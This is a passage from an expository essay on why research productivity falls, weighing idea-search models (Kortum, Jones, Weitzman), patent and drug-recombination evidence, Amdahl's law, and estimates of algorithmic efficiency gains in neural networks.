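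A shift like this can hide a good deal of progress. Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers, and one produces 100 units per worker while the other produces 200, for an average of 150. Better technology then raises their output per worker by 5%, to 105 and 210, but the more productive firm's share of workers drops to 40%. Average output per worker falls by 2%, to 147.

Asterisk also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute almost all of the decline in competition to weaker firms failing to catch up with the leaders. Share prices give some support to the market explanation too, because they now rise less on average when a company receives a patent. But investors would react the same way if the inventions had become less useful. The article says the underlying cause is unclear and suggests market power, regulation and poor financing as possibilities.

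Weak competition could explain some of the slowdown in recent decades, but it is a poor explanation for chips, because the number of transistors on an advanced chip doesn't depend on which company has the largest market share. Research productivity across the economy has also been falling since the 1930s, long before the recent slowdown began.

### Have patents changed?

Patents per research dollar could also have risen because companies patent more readily. If a company once filed one patent on a new engine and now files three on the engine's parts, the count triples even though its engineers have invented nothing more.

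The breakthrough measure helps with this, since minor variations on existing designs shouldn't score highly. It may not solve the problem entirely, because if companies file many patents in a fashionable field, the early ones will resemble many later ones whether or not they were especially useful. Breakthrough counts also don't measure how large each improvement is. An invention that makes engines 10% more efficient and one that makes them 1% more efficient each count as one patent. The patent evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that inventions per research dollar have collapsed, but it can't show whether each invention is still worth the same percentage.

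### Less able researchers

Research productivity can fall even if neither the supply of ideas nor their value changes. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people with the most talent for research tend to become researchers first, so the profession has to recruit less talented people as it expands. For example, suppose the best 100 researchers in a field each find one idea a year, and the next 100 each find half an idea. Adding the second group lowers the average from 1 idea a year to 0.75, even though the original researchers find as many ideas as before.

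Ekerdt and Wu estimate this effect from the distribution of earnings in research and other work, and conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. They consider this part of the decline temporary because it ends when the share of workers in research stops rising. Accounting for it nearly doubles the long-run income growth that a semi-endogenous model predicts.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which already allows for this, but only if pay reflects talent. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. One example is weak evidence, but if pay generally varies less than ability, spending overstates the growth of effective research.

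This matters a great deal for a constant staff, which never has to recruit less able people. If the average ability of chip researchers halved between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and β is about 0.15 instead of 0.2. The 1971 staff would then have put about two and a half times as many transistors on a chip by 2014 as in the earlier calculation. Their progress would still have slowed, from 35% a year to about 11%.

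### Evidence that would settle the unit

The most direct test would be to apply the same idea at different levels of performance. Suppose a gene adds 5 bushels an acre to an old variety of wheat that yields 100. Breeders could put it into a modern variety that yields 200 and grow both varieties, with and without the gene, in the same fields. The modern variety would gain 10 bushels if the idea is multiplicative and 5 if it is additive. A gain of less than 5 bushels would mean that later improvements had made the gene partly redundant. The result wouldn't depend on whether farmers bought the seed or on how economists calculate TFP.

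Researchers don't need a trial for some ideas, such as Webb's smaller transistor, because the percentage gain is the same on any chip. In software, they can add the same improvement to an old program and a new one and compare the gains.

Researchers would need to repeat such tests with many ideas from different decades and record how much work went into finding each one. They could then separate the number of ideas per researcher from the value of each idea. TFP and transistor counts combine the two, and patent counts measure only the number. Researchers would also have to include discarded ideas. Breeders keep the genes that still help modern varieties and drop the rest, so a trial of surviving genes alone would make ideas look more multiplicative than they are.

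## What kind of idea space keeps supplying improvements

A plant breeder may try hundreds of crosses and keep only the few that do better than the variety farmers already grow. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, models research in general this way. Researchers don't know how good a technique will be until they try it, so each trial is a draw from a probability distribution. Industry uses the best technique found so far, so performance, A, is the largest draw. How fast A rises depends on how many draws researchers make and on how common very good ideas are in the idea space, the set of possible improvements, found or not.

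### Records get rarer

A draw that beats every earlier draw is a record. If the distribution never changes, each of K draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the latest is a record is 1/K. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest of the K days measured so far, including today, is 1/K.

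Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in K draws, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/K. Kortum (1994) notes in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that this sum is close to ln K + 0.577. The first 1,000 draws produce 7.5 records on average, and the next 999,000 produce only about seven more, for a total of 14.4.

A team that makes 1,000 draws every year can expect 7.5 records in its first year, 0.7 in its second, 0.1 in its tenth and 0.01 in its hundredth. To keep finding 0.7 records a year, it would have to double its total number of draws every year. The shape of the distribution affects how much each record improves on the last, but not how many records the team can expect.

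### What a record is worth

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β), where β is a constant. With β = 3, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 100. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, because very large values are much more common than under a bell-shaped normal distribution.

Suppose the best draw so far is 10. One draw in 1,000 will beat it and one in 2,000 will exceed 12.6, so half of the draws that beat it will do so by at least 26%. If the best is 100, one draw in a million will beat it and one in two million will exceed 126. Finding the next record now takes a thousand times as many draws, but the chance that it improves on the last by at least 26% is still one half. On average, a record adds 1/β to the logarithm of A. Here that is a third, which is equivalent to a 40% gain. Seven such gains multiply A by about ten.

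Kortum's 1994 paper proves that only a Pareto distribution keeps the average percentage gain constant. In an exponential distribution (named for its tail, not for growth over time), the chance of exceeding x halves each time x rises by a fixed step, so each record beats the last by the same average *amount*. Ideas are therefore multiplicative with a Pareto tail and additive with an exponential one, but records become rarer at the same rate in both.

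So every idea can be worth the same percentage and a constant staff can still fail to produce exponential growth. If each of S researchers makes one draw a year, the chance that a draw beats the current best is A^(−β), and a success adds 1/β to ln A on average. Hence

**yearly growth of A = S ÷ (β × A^β).**

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1, where the difficulty exponent β is the exponent of the Pareto tail. A heavier tail means a lower β, so ideas get harder to find more slowly.

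Chips show a limitation of this model. The estimate of β = 0.2 would imply that half of all records multiply the number of transistors by at least 32, since 32^(−0.2) is one half. Real chips improved in much smaller steps. The estimate makes more sense if chip-making consists of many separate searches whose gains multiply. With 15 searches, each with a tail exponent of 3, doubling the draws in every search raises each component of performance by 26% and their product 32-fold. β for the whole chip is then 3/15, or 0.2, even though a typical record in any one search is only a modest improvement.

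Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had both stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random, and a patent is a draw that beats every earlier one. If total past research grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of new draws rises as fast as each draw's chance of beating the record falls. Patents then arrive at a constant rate, and if the distribution of ideas has a Pareto tail, each patent raises productivity by a constant percentage on average.

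His 1994 paper adds an economic reason why a constant population is a problem. Each record takes more work to find than the last, so people will pay for the search only if records also become more valuable, which happens when the number of customers grows. If the population and its skills stop growing, people in the model eventually choose to do no research, and progress ends.

### Combining old ideas

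Researchers also make new ideas by combining old ones, which might keep the supply from running out. Paul Romer pointed out in 1993 that the ingredients of a child's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If a recipe can include or omit each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number. According to the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 266 ingredients are enough to match the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Jones recounts that when Romer presented his calculations, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't useless, like chicken ice cream.

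In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modeled growth as the result of combining existing ideas. He concluded that the ultimate limit is our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than our ability to think of them. The psychohistory essay illustrates this with a society that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. The society tests every pair, and 1% work, yielding 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then accelerates sharply. Five rounds after the first there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, and one round later there are 153 million.

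If each test costs $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for only 21 million tests a year. Once possible ideas outnumber the tests society can afford, their number no longer matters. Growth in Weitzman's model can then settle into a steady exponential, because successful ideas raise income and some of that income pays for more tests.

As with Basnet and Magee's idea pool, a team with a fixed capacity does much worse than a society that tests every pair. If the team can test only 5,000 pairs per round, it has about 350 ideas after five rounds, compared with about 1,900 for the society.

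### The largest of K draws

Jones combines Weitzman's recipes with Kortum's draws. Each recipe's productivity is drawn from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe researchers have evaluated. He proves a theorem for almost any continuous distribution to find how fast the best recipe improves.

Let p be the chance that one draw exceeds some level x. The chance that all K draws fall below x is (1 − p)^K. If x is chosen so that p = m/K, this chance is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. The limit is about 5% for m = 3 and 90% for m = 0.1. For large K, the best of K draws therefore has about an 85% chance of lying between the level that three draws in K exceed on average and the level that one draw in 10K exceeds on average.

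Using the theorem, we can estimate the best of K draws by finding the level A that one draw in K exceeds. For a Pareto tail, setting A^(−β) equal to 1/K gives A = K^(1/β). For an exponential tail, setting e^(−A) equal to 1/K gives A = ln K.

If researchers evaluate all 2^N recipes that can be made from N ingredients, ln K is 0.693 × N. With an exponential tail, A then rises in proportion to N. This gives Jones's main result, that A grows exponentially if N does, without assuming a Pareto tail. In his model, though, N grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does.

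### What a constant staff would achieve

The table applies Jones's rule to a staff of constant size. Each search starts with about 1,000 evaluated ideas, the number of recipes ten ingredients can form, and A starts at 1. Teams that make separate draws make 1,000 a year. Teams that combine ingredients add one ingredient a year and evaluate every recipe.

| How the team searches | Distribution | How A grows | After 10 years | After 100 years |
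|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | Pareto, β = 3 | Power of time | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Separate draws | Exponential | Logarithm of time | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| All combinations | Exponential | Straight line | 2 | 11 |
| All combinations | Pareto, β = 3 | Exponentially | 10 | 11 billion |
| Draws that start from the current best | One 5% gain a year | Exponentially | 1.6 | 130 |
| Separate draws | Bounded | Growth ends | 1.001 | 1.001 |

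With separate draws, the total number of draws rises from 1,000 to 11,000 in ten years. Under a Pareto tail, A rises by a factor of the cube root of 11, or about 2.2. Under an exponential tail, the best draw rises by 35%, from ln 1,000 (6.9) to ln 11,000 (9.3). These results match Jones's formulas, in which the best draw grows as K^(1/β) under a Pareto tail and as ln K under an exponential tail.

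When the team evaluates every combination, it goes from 10 ingredients to 20 in ten years. Jones finds that with an exponential tail, A is proportional to the number of ingredients, N, so A also doubles. A constant staff working this way would produce straight lines for TFP like Philippon's. With a normal distribution, which has an even thinner tail, A grows only as the square root of N.

With a Pareto tail, (2^N)^(1/3) equals 1.26^N, so every new ingredient raises A by 26%, which makes it a multiplicative idea. Jones attributes this case to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar, who in 2020 assumed a Pareto tail and one new good per period, and found exponential growth.

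A search can also start from the current best, with each attempt having the same chance of improving it by the same percentage. Past successes then don't make later ones rarer, and growth is exponential, as in the quality-ladder models. Jones's basic model excludes this because its distribution is fixed, although he says one could easily let it shift. Kortum suggests that successful research might create general knowledge that improves later draws. A constant number of researchers would be enough only if the whole distribution moved up in proportion to A.

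In the bounded case, every draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling. One draw in K exceeds 1 − 1/K of the ceiling, so after 1,000 draws the team has only 0.1% left to gain.

Jones also finds one fixed distribution in which separate draws at a constant rate produce exponential growth. In this distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x falls as slowly as 1/ln x. Half of all new records would then at least square the previous best, so a technology at 100 would have an even chance of reaching at least 10,000 at its next improvement. Jones adds that this would make companies far more unequal in size than they are, and he offers the case to illustrate the mathematics rather than as a realistic theory.

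### Who tests the recipes?

The 11 billion in the table assumes that a staff of fixed size doubles the number of recipes it evaluates every year. The team has evaluated about a million recipes after ten years and about 10^33 after a hundred. If it could evaluate only 1,000 recipes a year, A would reach 4.7 after a century, exactly as with separate draws. A depends on how many recipes the researchers evaluate, even though combination ensures that they won't run out of new ones to try.

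Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, and researchers can discard bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance. He notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move among a rapidly growing number of possible continuations, and he quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Each doubling of the number of recipes produces 0.69 records on average, no matter how many recipes already exist. If researchers had to spend time only on records, their workload per ingredient would therefore stay constant.

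But a person who can dismiss a recipe without testing it must know something about which recipes resemble good ones. Jones's draws are independent, so one recipe gives no information about another. He leaves related recipes to future work, though he thinks his results would probably hold if the relationship faded quickly. Chess is also an easier case, because the number of moves available to a player doesn't double every year.

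The psychohistory essay shows that if every evaluation costs money, progress slows even when research spending keeps rising. Research budgets grow exponentially at best, while the number of recipes in Jones's model grows faster than exponentially.

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) instead limit how much a researcher can know. If the world has A ideas, one person can reach only A^p of them, with p between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, each researcher can reach 100 ideas when there are 10,000 and 1,000 when there are a million. In the version of the model where useful discoveries rise with the logarithm of the number of possible combinations, each researcher then makes ten times as many discoveries, but the stock of ideas is a hundred times as large, so percentage growth per researcher falls tenfold. This corresponds to β = 1 − p, or 0.5.

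Better search tools raise p. Agrawal and colleagues mention search engines and AI systems that predict which molecules might work as drugs. A constant staff would produce exponential growth only if p reached 1, meaning that every researcher could draw on everything anyone had ever discovered. According to the psychohistory essay, Agrawal and colleagues doubt that even AI could keep up with the number of combinations in the long run.

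Tools can also do the testing. Suppose a laboratory with a constant staff buys machines that double its total number of tests every two years. With a Pareto tail and β = 3, performance then rises 26% every two years, or about 12% a year. With an exponential tail, it still rises by the same amount every two years. The laboratory's staff is constant, but somebody has to keep improving the machines. If the machines get faster because of better chips, the growing number of chip researchers is part of the explanation for the laboratory's progress.

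Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, argue that AI tools could narrow the search. In their model, moderate use of AI encourages companies to combine ideas from distant fields, but heavy automation pushes them back towards safer combinations of similar ideas. Under full automation, the distance between combined ideas falls to zero. This result depends on their formula for the power of AI in research, which multiplies the share of tasks done by AI by the share done by people, each with an exponent. The product is always zero when people do nothing, so the result isn't evidence of whether fully automated research would fail.

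### Patents as a test

Kortum's theory and Jones's predict different patterns in patents. In Kortum's, researchers make separate draws from a Pareto distribution, and a steadily growing number of researchers produces a constant number of records a year. In Jones's, researchers evaluate every combination and the distribution has a thin tail, so records are small improvements and the number per year rises with the number of researchers.

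Kortum's 1994 paper reports that patent applications by Americans had shown little trend since the 1920s. Patents granted to residents of France, Germany and Britain showed no trend between 1952 and 1990, though Japan's rose. Jones's later figures show that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Including foreign inventors, the 2019 total was 390,000. Jones prefers the total because a country can use ideas from anywhere, while Kortum left out foreign patents because they mostly result from research done elsewhere.

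The increase is spread across many fields. Between 1950 and 1990, before the steepest rise, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes, at a weighted average of 3.6% a year. Breakthrough patents rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and about eightfold between 1980 and 2002, with computers and electronics contributing a large part of the later rise. Fort and colleagues also find that patents per unit of research have increased.

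This is fairly good evidence against a constant flow of inventions, but weaker evidence for Jones's explanation. He acknowledges that companies may patent more readily than they used to. Breakthrough patents were also roughly stable from 1950 to 1980, while his model predicts that they should have risen with the number of researchers.

Thin tails create another difficulty. With an exponential tail, the best idea beats the second best by a constant amount, so its percentage advantage shrinks towards zero as technology improves. Companies could then charge less and less above cost, so they would have little reason to do research. Jones says this doesn't match actual profit margins and that his model needs a richer theory of competition.

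### Recombination in drugs

Jones cites a study of American patents by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas as evidence of recombination. The study found that the share of patents combining existing technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. It also found that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

Patent classes only roughly show what an invention contains. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) measured ingredients more directly in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs. Chemists describe a drug partly by its functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how the molecule behaves in the body. Teng used an algorithm to identify 1,044 groups. A drug counted as novel if it contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used, and as a recombination if all its groups were known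 but its developer had never combined them before.

Between 1990 and 2010, the share of novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%, while the share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82%. Companies patented about 650 drugs a year throughout, so recombination kept up the number of new drugs as new ingredients became scarcer. These figures somewhat exaggerate the importance of recombination, because a combination that is new to one company may already be familiar to another. When Teng counted only combinations that were new to the whole market, their average share was 65% rather than 79%.

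Teng also fitted a growth model to these data, in which growth without recombination falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. This result comes from a simulation, and the steady number of patented drugs doesn't show that the drugs kept improving by a constant percentage. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, share prices rose more for those with novel groups, and later patents cited those drugs more often. The shift to recombination may therefore have lowered the value of the average drug.

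The data also cast doubt on the assumption that constant effort adds a constant number of ingredients. The number of new functional groups per year fell sharply, although the number of active companies rose from 116 in the early 1990s to 158 in the late 2000s. Companies that had already used more groups patented more drugs, roughly in proportion. But a company with 1% more groups adopted only 0.3% to 0.5% more new ones over the next five years, and other companies had already used many of those.

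Another problem with the formula 2^N is that it allows recipes of any length, but a molecule with too many functional groups makes a poor medicine. The average drug contained only 4.3 groups in the early 1990s and 5.4 in the late 2000s. If every drug had five groups, 1,044 available groups would allow about 10 trillion combinations. Having one more group to choose from would add about 50 billion, an increase of half a percent rather than the doubling that 2^N implies.

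If recipes have a fixed length, the number of combinations grows only as a power of N. Doubling a large set of ingredients multiplies the number of five-ingredient recipes by 32. Under a Pareto tail with β = 3, this makes the best recipe about three times as good, so if new ingredients arrive at a constant rate, the best recipe improves as a power of time instead of exponentially. Under an exponential tail, it improves only logarithmically. To get the faster growth shown in the table, researchers would have to keep making their recipes longer and evaluate all of them. Jones cites evidence that the average patent combines more technologies than it used to.

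### Do combinations replace what came before?

In both Kortum's model and Jones's, a new idea is progress only if it outperforms the old best. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) argues that recombinations rarely do this, because an idea that combines distant pieces of knowledge usually has a different function from any of its predecessors. The clock radio, for example, didn't replace the clock or the radio. If this is typical, recombination gives people more kinds of products but doesn't produce ever better draws from the tail of a single distribution, and counts of new combinations overstate how often technology improves.

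Edison's light bulb is one clear exception, since it combined existing parts and replaced older lamps. But newness seems to be a poor guide to importance. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) cites a 2013 test in which measures of an invention's later impact were better than measures of its initial novelty at identifying the inventions that had shaped a field.

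*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that existing combinations of technologies help predict which new ones are feasible, and that changes in how engineers write about technologies are early signs of what they will combine next. If such forecasts work, inventors' choices aren't independent draws, and a program could discard many poor combinations before anyone tests them. But predicting what inventors will combine is easier than predicting what will work best. A useful test would have a fixed number of researchers choose experiments with and without the forecasts, then compare how often each set of experiments beat the current best.

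### Ceilings and new paradigms

Combining ideas can't get past a physical limit, because all the recipes are subject to the same physics. A heat engine, for example, can convert at most a fraction 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₂ is the temperature of the heat source and T₁ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With steam at 900 K and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is 67%, so an engine that is 40% efficient can be improved by 5% only ten times. A team that made one such improvement a year would produce exponential growth for ten years, and nothing in its record would show that the growth was about to stop.

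The same arithmetic applies to Michael Webb's material that makes transistors 5% smaller. If part of a transistor is 50 atoms wide, 76 such discoveries would shrink it to about one atom. Computer scientists have also proved limits for some algorithms.

Some ceilings matter less than they seem to, because people care about the distance from the ceiling. If a factory raises the share of parts that work from 99% to 99.9%, output rises by less than 1% but the number of defects falls tenfold. In the bounded case above, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as 1/K, so the number of good parts per defect grows in proportion to K, without limit, just as it would with a Pareto tail and β = 1. Good parts per defect may be the more useful measure for a customer who needs thousands of parts to work at once.

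Engineers can also escape a ceiling by changing the design. A fuel cell makes electricity without first turning the fuel's energy into heat, so the limit on heat engines doesn't apply to it, though it has its own limit. When chip manufacturers could no longer keep shrinking memory cells cheaply, they began stacking them in layers.

If each new paradigm raises the ceiling tenfold and lasts thirty years, performance can grow by an average of 7.7% a year in log terms for as long as new paradigms keep arriving. But researchers also have to find the paradigms, and if they draw them from a fixed distribution, records become rarer here as well. The expected number of records reaches three at the 11th attempt, four at the 31st and five at the 83rd, so the total number of attempts has to grow about 2.7-fold for each new paradigm.

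New paradigms might instead make later ones easier to find. Jones points out that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, and he treats each invention as a possible ingredient for the next. A fixed number of researchers could then keep raising the ceiling at a steady percentage rate, but only if each paradigm made its successor easier to find by as much as earlier discoveries had made it harder.

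## Whether algorithmic gains multiply

The growth identity rests on the assumption that gains multiply when combined. In software, whether they do depends on how each gain affects the running time. A program that takes 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each runs for 100 seconds. If one programmer halves the number of steps and another halves the time per step, it runs for 25 seconds. The two twofold gains make a fourfold gain because the running time is the number of steps times the time per step.

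Running time can also be the sum of separate steps. Suppose the program spends 50 seconds reading data and 50 seconds calculating, and a programmer halves the calculating time three times.

| Halvings | Reading | Calculating | Total | Gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 s | 50 s | 100 s | |
| 1 | 50 s | 25 s | 75 s | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50 s | 12.5 s | 62.5 s | 1.20 |
| 3 | 50 s | 6.25 s | 56.25 s | 1.11 |

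The calculation is now eight times as fast, but the program is only 1.78 times as fast, and no amount of further work on the calculation can make it more than twice as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. By Amdahl's law, if one part takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast.

The programmer should have switched to reading after the first halving. Reading then takes 50 of the remaining 75 seconds, so halving it makes the program 1.5 times as fast. A team that alternates between the two parts cuts the total from 100 seconds to 75, 50, 37.5 and 25, an average speed gain of 41% per idea, and can continue as long as it finds ideas for both. With ten equal parts, it takes ten halvings to halve the total, and the average gain is 7%. Amdahl's law therefore reduces the gain from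 each idea, but it stops exponential growth only if some part stops improving.

### Gains that grow with the problem

Some ideas are worth more on large problems than on small ones. Insertion sort sorts a list by taking the items one at a time and moving each back past the larger ones. On a shuffled list of 1,000 items, it makes about 250,000 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. It makes at most 8,977 comparisons on the same list. Merge sort is 28 times as efficient as insertion sort for a thousand items and about 13,000 times as efficient for a million. A constant-factor gain, such as making each comparison 5% faster, is worth 5% at both sizes.

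If the lists people sort doubled in length every year, merge sort's speed advantage over insertion sort would also nearly double every year. A chart of that advantage would show exponential progress even if nobody had a new idea after merge sort.

Mathematicians have also proved that some methods can't get much better. Three items can be in six possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and sorting three items can take three comparisons. In general, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and n items have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so sorting by comparisons requires 2^k to be at least n!. For 1,000 items, the worst case takes at least 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort is within about 5% of that minimum, so a team looking for 5% reductions could find one more at most.

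The proof limits only the number of comparisons, so programmers can still save time by making each comparison faster. They can also sort numbers by their digits, which involves no comparisons.

### Solvers and other long records

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are simple sums, such as the cheapest animal feed with enough protein. Integer programming also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, as when an airline decides how many planes to buy. The mathematician Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell solvers for such problems, estimated that better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times as fast between 1988 and 2004. Computers became about 1,600 times as fast in the same period. The two gains multiply, for a combined speedup of about 5.3 million times, because solving time is roughly the number of operations times the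 time per operation.

For integer programming, Bixby ran successive versions of one commercial solver on the same machine and found that the 2007 version was about 29,000 times as fast as the 1991 one. That is a gain of 90% a year, compared with 66% a year for linear programming. These records are strong evidence that algorithmic gains can keep multiplying for a long time. But they don't include the number of developers, and the developers drew on decades of academic mathematics, including methods from the 1950s that earlier programmers had considered impractical, so we can't infer from them whether a constant staff would have been enough.

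*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) extended Bixby's record and summarised a 2013 survey by Katja Grace. Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulations, integer programming and SAT solvers, which check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In many of these areas, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware, usually through small steps. She advised treating the estimates as optimistic, because people notice problems where progress is fast.

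Measured progress in SAT solvers depends heavily on the choice of problems. Grace found gains of only 5–15% a year in competitions, with wide variation between problems. Retrospective studies, which used problems chosen afterwards, showed much faster progress.

Sherry and Thompson avoided some of this selection in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by collecting 113 families of algorithms, largely from textbooks. About half had improved little or not at all. For problems with a thousand inputs, 18% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware. For the same algorithms, the share was 30% with a million inputs and 43% with a billion. Sherry and Thompson counted how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and ignored constant factors, so their survey leaves out most 5% improvements.

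### The eight-month doubling

For neural networks, the usual measure is the efficiency gain, the factor by which an algorithmic change cuts the computation needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that efficiency had doubled about every eight months. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. (Spread evenly over eleven years, that total would be a doubling every nine months.)

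Ho and colleagues couldn't observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the conventional model is

capability = A × T,

where T is the computation used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers observe capability and T, and attribute whatever T doesn't explain to A, just as economists do with TFP. The model assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. It would fail for sorting.

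The estimate had other weaknesses. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that models with more computation tended to have better algorithms, and that allowing for this might cut the estimated progress to about a tenth. According to MIT CSAIL, one of the researchers acknowledged that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks that developers can tune a model for, such as coding and mathematics.

### Taking a language model apart

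In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They used ablation, which tests how much worse a system gets without one of its components. The test model was a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models since 2017. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

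A newer activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its inputs, raised efficiency by 17%. A newer way of representing word order raised it by 44%, and moving a step that rescales the signals inside the network raised it by 87%. With some smaller changes, these gains multiply to 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all these components together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. All the separate gains since the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

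They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Measuring the modern engine's value this way would exaggerate it.

The ablation results suggest that each change adds more, not less, once the others are in place. Suppose programmers have halved the running time of both parts of the 100-second program, which now takes 50 seconds. Undoing either change brings it back to 75 seconds, so ablation measures each as a 1.5x speedup, and multiplying the two predicts 2.25x. The actual speedup is 2x. On the original program, each change alone gave only a 1.33x speedup, which would predict 1.78x for both. Ablation overstates the combined gain because it measures each change with the other present, when it is worth more.

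If the programmers had both halved the running time of the same part, ablation would understate the total speedup. The program would take 62.5 seconds, each change would seem to give a speedup of 1.2, and the product would be 1.44 instead of the true 1.6. So the shortfall in the Transformer experiment is a good reason not to multiply ablation results, but it isn't evidence that ideas lose value as they accumulate.

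The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got 1.33 from curves fitted to many training runs, but they mention that comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

### Efficiency that grows with computation

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, like merge sort's over insertion sort. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. The part of a model's error that training can remove was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation raises its advantage about 2.4-fold. The gains from the other changes they tested showed little sign of increasing with scale.

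A second idea that depends on scale is how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. Developers who followed advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, trained their models on too little text. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wasted little computation in small models and much more in large ones.

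According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the first version of the paper put the total efficiency gain at 21,400-fold for developers at the growing frontier of computation, but only 155-fold for someone who had trained every model with the same 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every thirteen in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single idea, the Transformer.

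In the current revision, which stops at 2023, the frontier gain is 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000, about 6.5 times the new total. Better data, many small ideas or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

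The rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only some parts of the network work on each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

This matters for a constant research staff because the 63% a year comes from spending more on computation and requires no new ideas. Reading it as a steady flow of multiplicative ideas would wrongly credit researchers with that growth.

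### How far the result can be trusted

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations. The frontier in 2023 was about 65,000 times as large, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain. That estimate is 3,360-fold, but it would be 485-fold if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860-fold if the gap were 25% larger. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow its disadvantage, since far fewer researchers have worked on scaling it up.

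Forethought objects that they may have *underestimated* the role of scale. They treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but one later study estimates its gain at sevenfold for 10^22 operations, and another at twentyfold for 10^20. Both find that the gain grows with computation. Other gains can shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small training runs but hurts large enough ones.

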